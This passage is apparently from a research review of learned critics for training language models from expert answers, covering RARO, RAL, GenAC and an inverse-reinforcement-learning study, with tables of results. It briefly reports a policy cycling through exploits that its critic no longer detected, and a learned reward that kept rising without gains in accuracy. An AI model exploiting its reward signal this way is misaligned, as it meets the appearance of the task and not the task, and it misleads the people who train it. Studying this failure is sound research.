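The critic did better than cloning when demonstrations were scarce and worse when they were plentiful. However, much of the critic's information came from the ready-made scores. Maximising the average of helpfulness and harmlessness, with no learned critic, reached a win rate of 72.4% from the same starting point on the larger set of prompts. The demonstrations mattered more after fine-tuning, when maximising the two scores lowered the win rate to 73.8% and PARED raised it to 85.8%.

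### Learning to reason from expert answers

Maths problems are a harder test, because an answer can look like an expert's and still be wrong. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained models on questions and expert answers, without the expert's reasoning or a program to check results. In their method, RARO, one language model is both the policy, which reasons and writes an answer, and the critic, which compares that answer with the expert's and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. On the maths tasks, the critic's reward is 1 for picking correctly, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake, so a tie has the higher expected reward unless the critic is more than 55% sure. The policy's reward is 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

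The accuracies below are in percent, and the last column is for reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers:

| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | With a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles), 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath (general maths), 1.5 billion | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

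RARO recovered most of the checker's advantage over fine-tuning on the puzzles and more than a third of it on general maths. But it learned from about 131,000 puzzles and 103,000 maths problems with expert answers.

When Cai and colleagues trained the critic only on the policy's latest answers, the policy cycled through exploits that the critic no longer detected, and the smaller DeepMath model's accuracy fell to 35.4%, no better than fine-tuning. Mixing in older answers prevented this. Using the resulting critic to choose among 16 answers in a knockout tournament raised the larger model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. RARO's critic had trained against the policy throughout, unlike the frozen critic with which best-of-N collapsed on MolmoAct2.

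*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) describes RAL, a method in which a separate judge sees one answer at a time and estimates the probability that it is a reference answer. This probability is the model's only reward. RAL matched training with a checker on multiplying four-digit numbers, writing arithmetic expressions in code, and deriving chemical formulas. Larger judges and longer training both improved results. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, the model eventually outperformed one trained with exact rewards on the coding task, although RAL trained for longer than that baseline.

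Bou and colleagues suggest that the contest works as a curriculum, in which the judge first relies on superficial cues such as formatting, then on deeper differences once the model has matched those cues. Żołna, Reed and colleagues saw the opposite with robots, where the remaining differences were irrelevant details. This may be because a camera image has many irrelevant details, whereas a wrong product of two numbers differs from the right one only in its digits.

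### Scoring a model the critic never trained with

All of these critics trained alongside the model they scored. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) also tested critics on a different model's answers. They used Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 as the base models for their critics, and trained them on school maths, general science or medical questions. Each critic then picked the best of 16 answers from a third model, Qwen2.5, which had received only supervised fine-tuning.

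Accuracy was 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points higher than with random picking in all 18 combinations of critic and test set. Four of the 12 results for critics trained on a different subject are identical to the same-subject results, which may be a copying error, but the other eight show gains of 3.0 to 10.1 points. This is the most direct evidence from language models that a critic trained on demonstrations can guide a policy not involved in its training.

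These critics had learned from more than a contrast between expert and model, however. Fanconi and colleagues counted a model's answer as a good example if its final result matched the expert's, and as a bad one if it didn't. They also added expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as a changed number. An ablation on school maths shows how much this mattered:

| Training examples for the critic | Correct answer scored above an incorrect one | Accuracy of the trained model |
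|---|---|---|
| Expert against model | 62% | 31% |
| Sorted by final result | 77% | 56% |
| Sorted by final result, plus expert solutions with altered symbols | 85% | 56% |

With the plain contrast, the critic's scores depended more on an answer's format than on whether it was correct. One model reached 85.8% on school maths when the critic scored only the end of each solution, but 38.4% when it scored every token. Fine-tuning reached 70.1%. In some runs the learned reward kept rising without a lasting gain in accuracy.

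### Critics that reason before they score

A critic might extrapolate better if it could think about an unfamiliar answer first. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, compared two kinds of critic that estimate how likely a model is to finish a partial maths solution correctly. A score-only critic outputs a number straight away. Their generative critic, part of a method called GenAC, first writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Both learned on one set of problems, and Shan and colleagues measured their mean squared error on others:

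| Test problems | Shift from training | Score-only | Generative | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20.3% |
| Math500 | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39.3% |
| AIME24 | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (science) | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's relative advantage was at least twice as large on the two most distant sets as on familiar problems. However, both critics' absolute errors were smaller on AIME24 than on the problems they had trained on. AIME problems are hard, so the model probably failed most of them, and a critic that always predicts failure would then be nearly right.

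Reasoning also helped with ranking. The generative critic picked the best of eight possible next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the score-only critic and 12.5% for random guessing. When Shan and colleagues used the critics to train a model, its average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 51.9% with the generative critic and 50.4% with the score-only one. The generative critic required about twice as much computation per training step. RARO also depends on reasoning, since Cai and colleagues' critic output a tie every time without it.

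This is only indirect evidence about critics learned from demonstrations, because Shan and colleagues trained their critics on the model's own successes and failures, and changed the problems while keeping the model the same. Their results suggest that general intelligence cannot replace data about the policy. GPT-5 had an error of 0.129 when they told it the model's size and average success rate, and 0.164 when they didn't. Their much smaller trained critic had an error of 0.051. A stronger model may finish a solution that the weaker one would get wrong.

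### Where the parallel with robots breaks

The largest difference is that a written demonstration can be used to label other answers. If an expert's solution ends in 42, a solution ending in 41 is probably wrong. One recorded insertion provides no comparable way to judge a movement two millimetres to the left. Fanconi and colleagues' method depends on this labelling, so its success with unfamiliar models gives little reason to expect the same from a critic trained on twenty insertions. Where a full checker exists, the critic can have a smaller role. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies the critic's score by the checker's verdict, so even a human-looking answer scores zero if it fails the check.

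Open-ended writing is closer to the robot's situation, because no single result is correct. Cai and colleagues trained RARO on about 40,000 poems, and GPT-5 preferred the largest model's poems to the human originals 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% when the model was fine-tuned instead. The rewards went up and down during training, which had not happened with maths. Bou and colleagues had a model write abstracts for research grants from their titles alone. Scientists found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than those of leading commercial models. But all the reference abstracts came from funded grants, so the judge, like a critic trained on twenty successful insertions, could learn what a funded abstract looks like without learning why other proposals fail.
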